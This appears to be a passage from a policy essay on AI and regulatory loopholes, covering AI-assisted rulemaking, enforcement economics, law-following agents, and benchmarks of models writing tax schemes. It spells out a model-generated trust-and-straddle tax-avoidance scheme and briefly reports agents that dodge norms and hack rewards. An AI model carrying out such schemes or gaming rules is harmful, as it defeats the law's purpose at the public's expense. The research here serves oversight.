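An agency could give AI agents a draft rule, the rules around it and a goal a firm might have, such as earning the return on a loan while holding as little capital as possible. The agents would propose schemes that fit the wording. Officials would throw out those that wouldn't work, decide which of the rest defeat the rule's purpose, change the text and run the search again. Ascher (2026), in *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*, criticizes how American agencies have used language models,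 but counts finding weaknesses in draft rules among the tasks that might suit the models.

How well this works depends on how many gaps the search misses. Suppose a draft contains 20 gaps and a search has an 80 percent chance of finding each one. On average, four gaps survive. If the agency runs three independent searches, a gap survives only when all three miss it, which happens 0.8 percent of the time. The chance that any of the 20 survives is then about 15 percent.

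Three runs of the same model would not be independent, because they would tend to overlook the same gaps. Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, recommend that authorities use several systems from different vendors, trained on different data. Their advice is about monitoring financial stability, but it applies here too. They also describe a "defender's dilemma", in which an attacker needs only one weakness while the defender has to watch the whole system. Removing 19 of 20 gaps may achieve little if everyone can use the one that remains.

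Some gaps also open after adoption, for example when another agency changes a related rule or a new technology makes an old scheme cheap to carry out. The agency could repeat the search whenever a stronger model comes out. It would then notice some gaps before firms use them, but would still need a formal amendment to close them.

### Drafting in minutes

ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation planned to write regulations with Google's Gemini model. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, wanted rules to go from an idea to a complete draft, ready for White House review, in 30 days. He told colleagues that it shouldn't take more than 20 minutes to get a draft out of Gemini.

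One person who attended a demonstration in December remembered the presenter saying that Gemini could do 80 to 90 percent of the work. The sample document it produced there looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking, but a staff member recalled that it seemed to lack the text of the regulation. That omission matters because loopholes depend on a regulation's exact wording.

Another rule from the same department shows how much time faster drafting might save. It restored and updated procedural requirements from President Trump's first term, after he revoked two Biden administration orders on January 20, 2025. According to the National Law Review's *DOT Issues Final Rule to Reinstate and Expand Agency Enforcement*, the department proposed the rule on May 16, 2025, received 18 comments, and issued the final version on April 27, 2026, effective May 27. The process took 492 days from the revocation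 to the effective date, including 116 days before the proposal. If AI had cut those 116 days to 30, the process would still have taken 406 days, about 17 percent less.

The example may understate what AI could do, since the department was mostly restoring old text, while a technical safety rule can take years to write and attract far more comments. *DOT Cuts Software Timelines From 18 Months to 18 Weeks Using AI* (Smith, 2026) reports deputy secretary Steven Bradbury's claim that AI is already speeding up rule-making by helping staff digest tens of thousands of comments.

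Other agencies are trying similar tools. The Treasury, which writes tax regulations, has reported a tool that can draft regulatory documents and pick out regulations to rescind, according to *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026).

The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, told housing officials that its tool would cut rule-making time by at least 90 percent. According to FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD*, the pitch assumed that people need about 36 hours to review more than 100,000 comments. A former Labor Department employee called DOGE's assumptions about comment review "wildly incorrect". DOGE also built the tool to find rules to delete, which is probably easier than writing a rule that firms can't get around.

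The United Arab Emirates announced a broader plan in April 2025: a Regulatory Intelligence Office that would use AI to suggest changes to the law and speed up legislation "by up to 70%", as Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Law Isn’t Necessarily a Terrible Idea* reports. According to Telecom Review, the figure covers research, drafting, evaluation and enactment. It is a government forecast, so it is weak evidence of what AI has achieved.

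A UAE government white paper from January 2026, described in Pinsent Masons' *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and ‘dynamic’ regulatory regime*, sets out a more detailed plan to put the country's legislation, regulations and case law into one machine-readable system. The system would help officials notice problems as well as draft rules. It would point out gaps and conflicts, draft new text for officials to review and track what a law does once it is in force.

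But the white paper puts coherent and clear law ahead of faster law, and keeps an authorised person in command at every critical point. The country's Federal National Council is also mainly advisory. A legislature that can block a bill, or an agency that has to consult the public, would have more steps that AI cannot shorten.

### Linking supervisors' systems to firms'

Supervisors often learn about a workaround from reports that firms write themselves. In *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges*, Danielsson and Uthemann (2025) argue that PDF reports, database dumps and periodic inspections won't keep pace with firms that use AI. For example, they say a bank's AI system might find a derivatives contract that is economically equivalent to borrowing but counts differently under the leverage ratio, a rule that limits how much a bank can borrow relative to its capital.

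Danielsson and Uthemann propose connecting the supervisor's AI system directly to those of the firms. The supervisor would describe a possible rule change and ask how each firm's system would react. It would then combine the answers, send the result back and ask again, to see where the change would lead. In 2024 the Bank of England ran a similar exercise, in which financial firms worked through a market shock and adjusted their strategies as it developed. Danielsson and Uthemann think linked AI systems could do this much faster and in more rounds, without firms handing over their underlying data.

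This could help officials notice workarounds sooner, and it might help them choose between possible repairs. But a firm with a profitable workaround has little reason to connect a system that will reveal it. Firms would also learn from the questions which rules the supervisor is thinking of changing, so they could start preparing. Supervisors could compare a firm's answers with what it later does and punish firms that mislead them, but that takes time and works only if they spot the difference.

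Noticing problems faster also gives officials more to read. The US agency that oversees trucking companies handles about 500,000 inspections a year, and predicts that many fraudulent carriers escape them. FedScoop's *DOT considers taking humans out of the AI loop* quotes Ankur Saini, a technology chief at the Department of Transportation, who wants AI agents to take over low-risk tasks such as requesting documents, because otherwise "your human will always be your limiting factor". Requesting a document is a much smaller step than changing a rule, and other federal officials at the same event said people would stay involved.

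### Duties that start at a set size

Most of the delay in responding to money market funds was time spent deciding, and faster search and drafting would have done little to shorten it. Birdthistle's proposal for dealing with inundation does address this stage. Agencies would write provisional duties in advance, such as registration or disclosure, and these would take effect automatically once the money flowing through an unregulated channel passed a set amount. He also suggests a standing team that could issue interim orders within days, for the agency to confirm later. American agencies already have some emergency powers, within limits that courts enforce.

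The product in the earlier example starts with $10 million, doubles every quarter and reaches $2.56 billion before the regulator closes the gap. If the duties started at $100 million, they would apply after about ten months, when the product was about 4% of that size.

The political advantage may matter more than the time saved. Officials would decide on the trigger before the product had customers or lobbyists to defend it, so they would be less exposed to the charge of "industry infanticide".

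Firms could try to stay below the threshold by splitting their activity, much as banks split large deposits through CDARS. A promoter with AI agents could run 30 small channels of $90 million each without setting off the trigger. Officials could count related channels together, but they would have to decide which channels are related.

Danielsson and Uthemann warn that trading halts and similar automatic measures may fail against AI systems that anticipate them. But they want central banks to commit in advance to lending automatically in a crisis, because anticipation helps in that case. If AI systems can predict that the central bank will step in when prices fall by a certain amount, they gain nothing by coordinating on strategies that pay only if prices fall further. Similarly, a promoter who knows that registration starts at $100 million may keep a product smaller, which limits the harm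 if few others do the same.

In *From innovation delta to regulatory singularity*, Zhang (2025), who directs the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, suggests a milder form of automatic rule. Parts of the rule would adjust when data cross a threshold, but only within limits that officials set beforehand. This works for a number such as a capital requirement, but it would not help when a firm has found a product that the rule's categories don't cover.

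### When the rules are software

Zhang also wants regulators to publish some rules as code. Regulators could then send an update straight to firms' systems, and a trading platform could check each transaction against the new rule. That would shorten the last stage of the response lag, which is bringing a rule into force. Firms would still be responsible for following the rule's spirit as well as its letter.

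An agent economy, a market in which AI agents trade with each other under rules set by an operator, would go further, because its rules are part of the software that runs it. The operator could write a fix and install it for every agent at once. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev et al., 2025) distinguishes agent markets by whether people design them on purpose and by how open they are to the ordinary economy. Openness could make a fix less effective, because agents in an open market may be able to move a banned deal somewhere else, while those in a closed market have to accept the new rule or stop trading.

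Suppose an operator pays a rebate to every new buyer, and some agents create thousands of identities to collect it. The operator first has to notice that the rise in new buyers is not real growth. Then it has to decide what counts as abuse, since one person might have good reasons to run several agents. It may also owe something to agents that planned around the old rule.

If noticing a loophole takes three days and deciding on a repair takes four, the response takes a week even when the software installs the repair in a second. If agents then find the next gap within an hour, and the rule stops working as soon as they do, it works about 0.6 percent of the time. The operator could shorten both stages by letting an AI system make the decision, but would then be trusting that system to tell abuse from ordinary use.

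Some operators choose to delay their own changes. Many blockchain protocols, which are sets of programs that run on a blockchain, have a timelock, code that holds an approved change for a fixed period before it takes effect. During that period, users can inspect the change and withdraw their money if they don't like it. This protects them from an operator or group of voters that might use a sudden change to take their funds.

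The delay also leaves known faults unfixed for longer. In 2021 the lending protocol Compound adopted an update with a bug that let some users claim far more of its tokens than they should have received, worth tens of millions of dollars. Nobody could switch off the payments, and the fix had to go through a procedure that took about a week. The protocol's rules were entirely software, but its users had chosen a procedure that prevented overnight changes.

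### What faster rules could lose

American agencies have to give reasons for their rules, and courts can strike down a rule when the reasons are poor. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* reports a warning from former federal officials that courts may overturn actions associated with AI. *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) reports concerns that AI could make agency decisions harder to explain and defend. Jones and Ünel, in *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?*, also think that agencies may lose transparency in exchange for efficiency.

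A May 2026 court ruling shows part of the problem. DOGE staff gave ChatGPT descriptions of hundreds of grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities, asked whether each related to diversity, equity and inclusion, and then canceled more than 1,400 grants. The government argued that ChatGPT's answers had only provided context. As Ascher explains, the court treated the answers as the government's own, because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt, set the criterion and adopted the results.

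The court ruled against the cancellations because they violated free speech and equal protection, so the ruling does not stop agencies from using AI. But an agency that adopts a model's reasoning has to defend that reasoning as its own.

A defeat in court can delay a rule by more time than AI saves. Suppose an agency has to start again whenever a court strikes down its rule. If each attempt takes T months and fails with probability p, the expected time to a rule that survives is T ÷ (1 − p), leaving out the time spent in court. A careful process that takes 24 months and has a 10 percent chance of failure averages 26.7 months, while a faster one that takes 18 months and has a 40 percent chance of failure averages 30. In this example, the faster process takes longer on average once its chance of failure passes about a third.

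In their work on AI in financial regulation, Danielsson and Uthemann also ask who is accountable when a regulator's AI system makes a decision, and how a firm could challenge the decision if neither the system's owner nor a judge can understand the explanation. They think limiting AI to advice would not solve this for long, because officials who come to depend on the advice may have no alternative to accepting it.

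One reply is that agencies can choose tasks whose results officials can check. Ascher recommends using language models only where accountable officials can meaningfully review the output. Testing a draft rule for loopholes fits that condition fairly well. An official can compare a proposed scheme with the rule's wording and judge whether it works without knowing how the model found it. A whole rule written by a model is harder to check, because the official has to work out what the model left out.

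Quick repairs could also create new gaps. Zerzan, the Transportation Department's general counsel, told colleagues that "we want good enough", according to ProPublica. That standard may suffice for a routine notice, but a loophole repair has to withstand people searching for its weak points. Each new provision can also interact with all the old ones. If an agency with a rulebook of 1,000 provisions closed 400 loopholes by adding one provision for each, the number of pairs of provisions would rise from 499,500 to 979,300, giving the next search almost twice as many places to look.

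Agencies could test each repair as they would a new rule, and let provisional repairs expire unless officials confirm them. They could also rewrite old provisions instead of adding new ones. Researchers have begun to test whether AI-written repairs hold up, which matters because a regulator that produces 400 bad repairs a year would be worse off than one that produces ten good ones.

Frequent repairs to rules can burden businesses even when each repair is good. Marie Chowdhry, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, expects businesses in the UAE to face faster regulatory changes under the new system and to need better ways of responding. Zhang, who wants regulation to keep up with markets almost in real time, accepts that markets need some predictability and that careful law-making often has to be slow. Checking products after every update would burden a small lender far more than a large bank with its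 own AI agents. Rapid repair could therefore give an advantage to the firms that are best at finding loopholes.

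## The case for rules that do not depend on quick repair

Being the first to use a loophole is valuable only if the firm keeps what it earns. *Innovation-Framing Regulation* (Ford 2013) describes how banks made most of their profit on complex debt products soon after launching them, in the years before the 2008 financial crisis. Profits fell sharply once rivals copied a product, so banks brought out new ones faster and faster.

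Some people think officials should focus on removing the reward for being first. If a tax authority can reclaim a firm's whole gain five years later, with interest and a penalty, it hardly matters that the firm's AI agent found the loophole in an afternoon. Officials can do this by applying a broad standard afterwards, closing the loophole retroactively or making firms disclose their schemes. They can also require permission before a launch, or limit a new product's size at first.

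### When a scheme still pays

Suppose a scheme earns a gain G and costs C to find and carry out. With probability p, officials catch it, take back the gain and charge a penalty P as well. The scheme is worth trying if

(1 − p)G − pP − C > 0

which is the same as p < (G − C) ÷ (G + P). With G = 100, P = 40 and C = 5, the break-even value of p is 95 ÷ 140, or 0.68. If AI search cuts C to zero, it rises to 0.71. An authority that catches three-quarters of such schemes deters them in both cases, and one that catches half deters them in neither.

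The penalty matters much more than the cost of the search:

| Penalty on top of repaying 100 | Break-even p if the scheme costs 5 | Break-even p if it costs nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 0.48 | 0.50 |

The first row shows that repayment alone hardly deters anyone, because a firm that paid nothing for the idea risks only having to return the money.

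The calculation also assumes that the scheme's cost was small compared with its gain. For a small business that could save 6 by spending 5, with a penalty of 2.4, the break-even value of p is 0.12. If the cost falls to zero, the break-even value rises to 0.71. Cheap search therefore changes little for a large bank but a lot for people who could not previously afford the advice, such as the corner grocer in Fleischer's comparison. Auditors also have the least reason to pursue small schemes, because each audit recovers little.

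Officials who act slowly can still lose money, because a firm has the use of the gain until it repays. If a firm can earn 5 percent a year and pays the 100 and the penalty of 40 five years later without interest, the payments cost it only about 110 in today's money, and the break-even value of p rises from 0.68 to 0.87. Charging interest at the firm's own rate of return brings it back to 0.68.

### Standards that a court applies afterwards

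A rule sets out in advance what is allowed, while a standard states an aim that someone applies later. *Rules v. Principles as Approaches to Financial Market Regulation* (2009) notes that detailed rules let firms "tick-the-box" to guarantee that they comply. A loophole in a rule therefore works until somebody changes the wording, whereas a judge applying a standard can reject a scheme that defeats its aim straight away.

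Precise rules may also encourage firms to operate close to the legal limit, especially once software can check compliance. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (2026) simulates firms that learn how to respond to regulation. When the simulated regulator turned its rules into fixed, machine-checkable conditions, the share of conduct close to the legal limit rose from 36.7% to 41.1%. The simulation shows how this could happen but does not estimate how real firms behave.

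The broadest standard of this kind is a general anti-avoidance rule, which applies across a whole tax system. It lets the authority cancel the benefit of a scheme that satisfies every specific provision but defeats their purpose. Canada has had one since 1988 and the UK since 2013. US judges developed a similar test, the economic substance doctrine, and Congress put it into statute in 2010. Under this test, a transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position apart from tax, and the taxpayer must have a substantial non-tax purpose.

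The American penalty is 20 percent of the unpaid tax if the taxpayer disclosed the transaction and 40 percent otherwise. A taxpayer cannot avoid it by showing that a lawyer approved the scheme, so an opinion written by AI would offer no protection either.

Courts can also defeat a scheme by reading a specific provision according to its purpose. In 2004, UBS and Deutsche Bank paid bonuses in shares of companies they had set up for this purpose, with conditions attached that brought the shares within a tax exemption. UBS's employees, for example, would forfeit their shares if the London stock index rose past a certain level within about three weeks. In 2016 the UK Supreme Court decided that Parliament had meant the exemption for restrictions with a genuine business purpose, so the tax was due. The ruling came twelve years after the bonuses, but it didn't require Parliament to change the law.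 This is what the members of the German project on legal vulnerabilities mean when they say that courts absorb most exploits.

### How flexible rules fail

People subject to a standard can find it hard to know what it allows. *Principles-Based Securities Regulation in the Wake of the Global Financial Crisis* (Ford, 2010) illustrates this with speed limits. A rule might set the limit at 90 kilometres an hour, whereas Montana for some years had a standard that required drivers to go no faster than was reasonable and prudent. The state's supreme court found the standard so vague that it violated the constitutional right to due process, and Montana dropped it in 1999.

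Anti-avoidance rules have the same problem, and legislators often respond by narrowing them. The British rule applies only if entering into the arrangement "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action". This protects ordinary tax planning but also lets through schemes that are clever but not outrageous. Officials may also use a vague power sparingly. From 2011 to 2022, IRS examiners needed a senior official's approval to apply the economic substance doctrine to a large company.

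Financial regulators tried a different kind of flexibility before 2008. They set broad aims and let firms work out the details, reasoning that firms better understood their own fast-changing business. Basel II, the 2004 international agreement on bank capital, let the largest banks use their own models to decide how much capital they needed. These models estimated much lower risk than the standard methods did, so banks that were allowed to use them generally did, and borrowed more. Ford's 2013 study concludes that broad principles without a way to check how firms apply them "will be gamed".

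Part of the explanation is that firms gradually bend the meaning of a vague term in their own favour, particularly when the product is new and nobody is sure how the term applies. A regulator needs people to challenge those interpretations. In one SEC programme, seven staff members oversaw five of the largest American brokerage firms, and they had completed no inspections in the eighteen months before one of the firms, Bear Stearns, collapsed. In March 2009 the head of Britain's Financial Services Authority, until then the leading advocate of regulation by principles, announced a change of philosophy, according to Investment Executive.

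These failures are weaker evidence against anti-avoidance rules than they appear, because under Basel II banks applied the principle to themselves and benefited from a lenient reading. A tax authority that invokes an anti-avoidance rule wants a strict reading, and a judge decides between the authority and the taxpayer. The staffing problem still applies, though, since an authority with too few people will not bring the case.

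Compared with rules, standards also shift more of the cost of deciding what the law means from regulators to a larger group of people later on, as the legal scholar Louis Kaplow pointed out in 1992. Ford adds that wealthy firms can shape what a principle requires at this later stage, after the public has stopped paying attention. If AI makes legal argument cheap, it could help smaller parties take part in that stage, or it could let large firms dominate it even more.

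Ford's 2010 article suggests that a few requirements, such as bank capital, may work better as fixed limits, because these are simple and save regulators' time. She does not recommend going back to precise rules on a large scale. In *Financial Innovation and Flexible Regulation* (2014), she says that innovators are very good at getting around such rules, which is one reason regulators turned to principles. She thinks predictability depends less on the wording of a provision than on whether regulators and firms share an understanding of it. But AI agents could propose schemes that no regulator or firm has discussed.

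### Backdating a repair

Legislators can also close a specific gap and apply the change to deals already made, as in the American case *United States v. Carlton*. In October 1986 Congress let estates deduct half the proceeds from selling a company's shares to its employee ownership plan. The law did not require the dead person to have owned the shares. In December an executor, Jerry Carlton, used $11.2 million of an estate's money to buy shares in the telephone company MCI. Two days later he sold them to MCI's employee plan for $10.6 million, which cut the estate's tax by about $2.5 million.

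The IRS announced in January 1987 that it would not accept such deductions, and in December Congress amended the law retroactively to its original date. The estate lost the tax saving and had already lost about $600,000 on the shares. The Supreme Court upheld the amendment in 1994, though Carlton had relied on the law as it stood. Carlton gained nothing by acting within two months of the law's passage, even though Congress took a year to respond.

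The Court stressed that Congress had acted promptly and reached back only a little over a year, so the ruling does not support unlimited backdating. The US Constitution and the European Convention on Human Rights also forbid retroactive criminal punishment. The Convention protects property too, although judges give governments considerable discretion on tax. In 2011 the English Court of Appeal accepted a 2008 law that cancelled a tax scheme using Isle of Man partnerships, including for past years.

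These limits generally let legislators take back a gain but make it much harder to punish someone for conduct that was lawful at the time. A backdated repair therefore usually belongs in the first row of the table, where the penalty is zero. It works best when the scheme costs money to carry out, as Carlton's did, and when firms are almost certain that the repair will come.

Closing a loophole retroactively can hurt people who never set out to exploit one. A lender might offer a product for years under a reading of the rules that everyone shares before a legislature decides that the reading was a loophole. Governments often compromise by applying a repair from the day they announce it. This stops new business at once and gives fair warning, but it lets a firm keep whatever it earned before that day. An AI agent that launches a product quickly and on a large scale could earn a lot before the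 announcement.

### Disclosure, permission and waiting periods

A duty to disclose raises p, because officials no longer have to find the scheme themselves. The UK has required promoters of many tax schemes to report them since 2004, and officials have used the reports to change the law. Ideally, the promoter reports before the first customer signs up, when a repair can still prevent the loss.

Firms with the most to hide have the least reason to report. Under the American penalties, a firm that saves 100 in tax risks losing 140 if it stays silent and 120 if it discloses. If its chance of being caught when silent is 30 percent, it does better by disclosing only if that chance stays below 35 percent. Disclosure is meant to attract attention, so halving the penalty from 40 to 20 is a weak incentive. Authorities therefore also fine people for failing to report, and put the duty to report on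 advisers and promoters, who handle many clients and are easier to find.

Requiring permission first removes the early gain altogether, because the firm earns nothing until an official agrees. *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe, 2026) proposes this for the US government's own use of AI. Congress would forbid AI in certain sensitive functions, such as criminal investigations, and could then pass a law to allow a specific system after reviewing its design and test results. Developers could build and test prototypes without permission. O'Keefe argues that judging claims about one system is much easier than writing rules in advance for every system somebody might build.

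Regulators could also require approval before a firm sells a new financial product. An official who reviews a proposed product can ask what it is for and refuse it for reasons that nobody thought to put in a rule. Approval could cover only a small number of customers at first, expire after a set time and lapse if the firm breaks its conditions.

Requiring permission also means that when officials fall behind, the queue of applicants grows rather than the backlog of open loopholes. The public is safer, but customers lose useful products, and established firms gain because their competitors are waiting for approval.

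Most permission systems have exemptions, and firms look for gaps in those. Canadian law normally required anyone selling securities to the public to publish a detailed disclosure document. It exempted commercial paper, a type of short-term loan to a company. Officials thought that only sound institutions could sell commercial paper, that little could go wrong in 270 days, that credit rating agencies would check it and that only expert investors would buy it. Banks then used the exemption, with its wording unchanged, to sell a new kind of paper tied to risky long-term assets, including credit derivatives on American subprime mortgages. As each batch came due, they repaid it by selling more. In 2007 nervous investors stopped buying, and thousands of ordinary savers were left with paper they could not cash in.

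Size caps work by reducing the gain, G. If a scheme costs 5 to set up and a cap limits its gain to 4, nobody will bother. But if AI cuts the cost to almost nothing, a gain of 4 is enough to make the scheme worthwhile. Firms could also split their activity to get around a cap, just as they could with Birdthistle's thresholds. The cap would still limit how much harm any one product did before officials noticed it.

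A waiting period gives officials time to study a product before it has customers. If the application is public, competitors can study it too, and the inventor loses part of the lead that Ford describes. This would reduce the reward for finding a loophole first, but it would also reduce the reward for developing a useful new product.

Operators of software markets can delay the payment instead of the launch. Some blockchain systems make users wait about seven days to withdraw money, so that others can challenge a false claim. The operator of an agent economy could similarly hold unusually large gains and cancel those that turn out to come from abuse. It would not have to chase an anonymous seller for repayment, because it would still hold the money.

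### Swamping the auditors and courts

Every device that works after the event depends on p, the chance that a scheme is pursued all the way to repayment, and AI could lower it. Suppose an authority can pursue 80 schemes a year to that point. If firms run 100 schemes, p is 0.8, and with a gain of 100, a penalty of 40 and free search, the average scheme loses 12. If firms run 400, p falls to 0.2 and the average scheme earns 72. The average scheme breaks even at 112 schemes. Each additional scheme makes the others slightly less likely to be pursued, so a firm that expects many others to try has more reason to try too.

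Legislators could raise the penalty to compensate. The smallest penalty that deters a free scheme is G(1 − p) ÷ p, which at p = 0.2 is 400, or four times the gain. Courts may refuse to impose that for breaking a vague standard, and some firms could not pay it. Insurance can also weaken the deterrent. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, report that some participants doubted whether liability would make the companies behind AI agents more careful. To preserve the deterrent, insurers would have to price the risk accurately or push their clients to reduce it, but in cybersecurity they seem not to have improved their clients' practices.

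AI could also slow each case. A firm that once settled because a dispute was too expensive could contest every point with AI-written arguments, each plausible enough to need an answer. If this doubled the work per case, the authority would finish 40 a year, and schemes would become profitable at 56 instead of 112. *Can we rely on law*, the forum essay on controlling AI development, concludes that existing ways of confining loopholes work but are "leaky and slow", and would probably get worse if AI accelerated the legal system.

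A tax authority doesn't always have to challenge each taxpayer's scheme separately. If 400 taxpayers use ten designs, ten test cases may settle them all. This has long helped governments, because promoters made money by selling one design to many clients. An AI system could give each client a slightly different design at almost no extra cost, and then a ruling against one would settle less about the others. Judges could rule more broadly in response, and auditors could use AI to group similar schemes. So far there is little evidence about which side would gain more.

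### Agents that follow the law

Developers might also prevent some schemes by building AI agents that refuse to carry them out. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, argue that the law should impose duties on AI agents about as broad as those on people, and require developers to design agents that rigorously obey them. Such an agent would refuse illegal orders and would not use illegal means to carry out legal ones. This would address what Kane calls evasion, such as Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests.

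O'Keefe's 2026 article says that the law will always have gaps and that clever AI systems will be good at finding them. Designing an agent to follow the law cannot stop it from using a loophole, because loopholes "remain legal by definition". This is one of his reasons for adding a requirement of permission.

Whether a loophole is legal depends partly on the law around it. Where a general anti-avoidance rule applies, a tax scheme can satisfy every specific provision and still fail. But a failed scheme is usually not a crime. The taxpayer owes the tax and perhaps a penalty, so an agent that refused only illegal acts could still try the scheme. To stop it, developers would have to give the agent a stricter duty, such as refusing any scheme that a court would probably reject.

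That duty requires the agent to predict what courts will do. Workshop participants discussed how well AI systems can do this, and whether an agent should read laws by their text or by their purpose. An agent that follows the text will use loopholes freely, while one that follows the purpose has to decide what the purpose is and might refuse ordinary transactions that legislators never meant to prevent. The workshop report also suggests that agents should probably not obey many laws perfectly, since people often resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic laws.

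Training an agent to follow norms may not solve the problem either. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) warns that agents trained to respect norms are prone to norm avoidance, which means formally obeying a norm while getting around its purpose. It also argues that artificial agents, unlike people, cannot have insincere intentions. A person who adopts a dog only to be allowed outside, for example, can claim to have wanted a dog. If the paper is right, investigators could examine why an agent chose a scheme, and tests based on purpose would be easier to apply to agents than to people.

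It is optimistic to expect regulators to establish the purpose behind a language model's scheme. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) notes that methods for explaining a model's output are often unreliable and can misstate its reasons. Models are also poor at judging their own schemes. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) reports that they flagged only 37 percent of the loopholes that training had led them to. A firm could also write its instructions to suggest an innocent purpose.

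A firm whose agent turns down doubtful schemes would lose business to one whose agent accepts them, so few would choose the stricter agent voluntarily. *Legal Alignment* suggests testing agents before deployment and, in high-risk fields, requiring certification from the government or an approved third party. A tester could check whether an agent refuses known schemes, such as the bank bonuses of 2004. Grading an agent's response to a loophole that no court has considered would be harder.

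## Tests of whether AI systems find loopholes that work

Testing whether AI systems can find loopholes usually requires an expert to judge whether each proposed loophole works. In the most direct test, *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025), the researchers asked language models to write tax schemes and had tax-law experts grade them.

### Writing tax schemes from scratch

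The researchers started from 36 known American schemes. They took 29 from the IRS's public list of abusive transactions, four from court cases, two from well-known flaws in the 2017 tax law and one from an IRS news release. These sources are written to leave out the details needed to copy a scheme, so the researchers had to reconstruct the steps. Each scheme took at least nine hours of expert time, in a field where many lawyers charge more than $1,000 an hour.

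For each known scheme, the researchers gave a model the relevant legal text, the taxpayer's starting position and the goal, such as creating a deductible loss, and asked it to propose the steps. OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both released in 2024, wrote 36 schemes each. An expert graded them from 0, for a scheme that would fail even with substantial changes, to 3, for one that worked under the law supplied, met the goal and made commercial sense. A scheme could earn a 3 without resembling the known one.

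Eleven of o1-preview's schemes and seven of Claude's scored 3, so a quarter of the 72 schemes worked. Most of o1-preview's other schemes scored 0.

That success rate probably overstates what these models could have done on their own. The researchers had cut the legal texts, some hundreds of pages long, down to the parts that the known scheme used. A firm looking for a new loophole doesn't know which parts matter. Every prompt was also based on a known scheme, so the model never faced a problem without a solution.

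But each model had only one attempt per prompt, whereas a firm could ask a thousand times and keep the best answers. The models might also have seen public accounts of the schemes in training, though the researchers doubt this helped much. In another test, newer models had to fill in one missing step of a known scheme, and even the best matched the original in only slightly more than half of cases.

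### A scheme that appears to be new

One of o1-preview's successful schemes appears to be new. It uses a common trust fund, in which a bank pools several customers' money and passes the fund's gains and losses on to them for tax purposes. It also uses a straddle, a pair of opposite bets in which one side gains what the other loses. An investor could sell the losing side to claim the loss and keep the winning side untaxed until a later year, but Section 1092 of the US tax code restricts this.

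Suppose a taxpayer owns 90 percent of a fund and two charities, which pay no tax, own the rest.

1. The fund sets accounting periods shorter than the tax year and buys a straddle.
2. The market moves, so one side is down $10 million and the other is up $10 million. The fund sells the losing side, and $9 million of the loss goes to the taxpayer.
3. The taxpayer leaves the fund.
4. In a later accounting period of the same tax year, the fund sells the winning side. The $10 million gain goes to the charities, which owe no tax on it.

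The fund avoids the restriction in Section 1092 by selling both sides in one tax year. The taxpayer has a $9 million loss to deduct, although the fund as a whole broke even. Blair-Stanek and colleagues found no published source that describes this use of accounting periods. They can't rule out that an unpublished tax plan was in the model's training data, but think it unlikely because advisers guard such plans closely. The team passed the scheme to researchers at the IRS.

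In an article excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *ChatGPT Generates a Novel Tax Strategy* (2026), the same researchers call the scheme "probably a loser in court" and say that taxpayers would likely have to report it to the IRS. It earned a 3 because it works under the legal texts in the prompt, but a court would also consider the rest of the law. An obvious challenge would be under the economic substance doctrine, since the two sides of the straddle cancel out. Some of the other 17 schemes might also fail in court.

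Even so, a scheme that would lose in court can make money if officials rarely challenge it, so a firm could profit from this kind of search without finding 18 schemes that would win in court.

### Models as judges of schemes

A firm could save expert time if a model could filter out the bad schemes first. Blair-Stanek and colleagues tested this with three reasoning models from 2025 and an older open model, Llama 3.3. They asked the models whether each scheme was viable, meaning that a taxpayer could make a reasonable legal argument for it, and separately whether it was correct under the law. Many real schemes are viable but incorrect, and their users hope not to be audited.

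For each of the 36 schemes, the researchers also changed one step so that the scheme clearly failed. An expert would not call any of the altered schemes viable.

| Model | Real schemes judged viable | Altered schemes judged viable |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 35 of 36 | 12 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 35 of 36 | 20 of 36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34 of 36 | 14 of 36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 36 of 36 | 31 of 36 |

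On the stricter question, the three reasoning models judged none of the altered schemes correct, but the researchers had edited the altered steps until they got that result. In earlier versions, the models kept assuming extra facts that would have made the schemes work. The researchers had to add text ruling out those facts, which nobody would do for a firm's new schemes.

The reasoning models also graded a sample of the schemes that o1-preview and Claude 3.5 wrote. The researchers compared these grades with the expert's using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two graders put everything in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.48 for o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.30 for Claude Sonnet 4, which never gave a grade of 0 and graded half the schemes higher than the expert did. In an earlier check on the easier task of grading a single missing step, o1's correlation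 with a human expert was 0.89.

### Flaws planted in statutes

Sadler and Sherburn (2025), in *Legal Zero-Days*, asked models to find legal flaws without telling them what a taxpayer or firm wanted to achieve. The title comes from "zero-day", the software term for a flaw that nobody has yet discovered. Their main example is a clause in Australia's constitution that had barred dual citizens from parliament since 1901. In 2017, people realised that several members were breaking it, and the deputy prime minister had to resign.

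Volunteer lawyers took real laws on subjects such as food safety and data privacy and made small changes that looked reasonable but broke them. In one case, they narrowed some definitions so that the law no longer prohibited conduct it was clearly meant to cover. Each puzzle took a lawyer three to ten hours to write. Six models then received the original and altered versions and had to identify the serious problem and explain why it mattered.

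Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 10 percent correct, but the margin of error was 13.5 percentage points, so its score is statistically indistinguishable from zero. OpenAI's o3 got 6.7 percent, and the other four models got between 1.9 and 5.2 percent.

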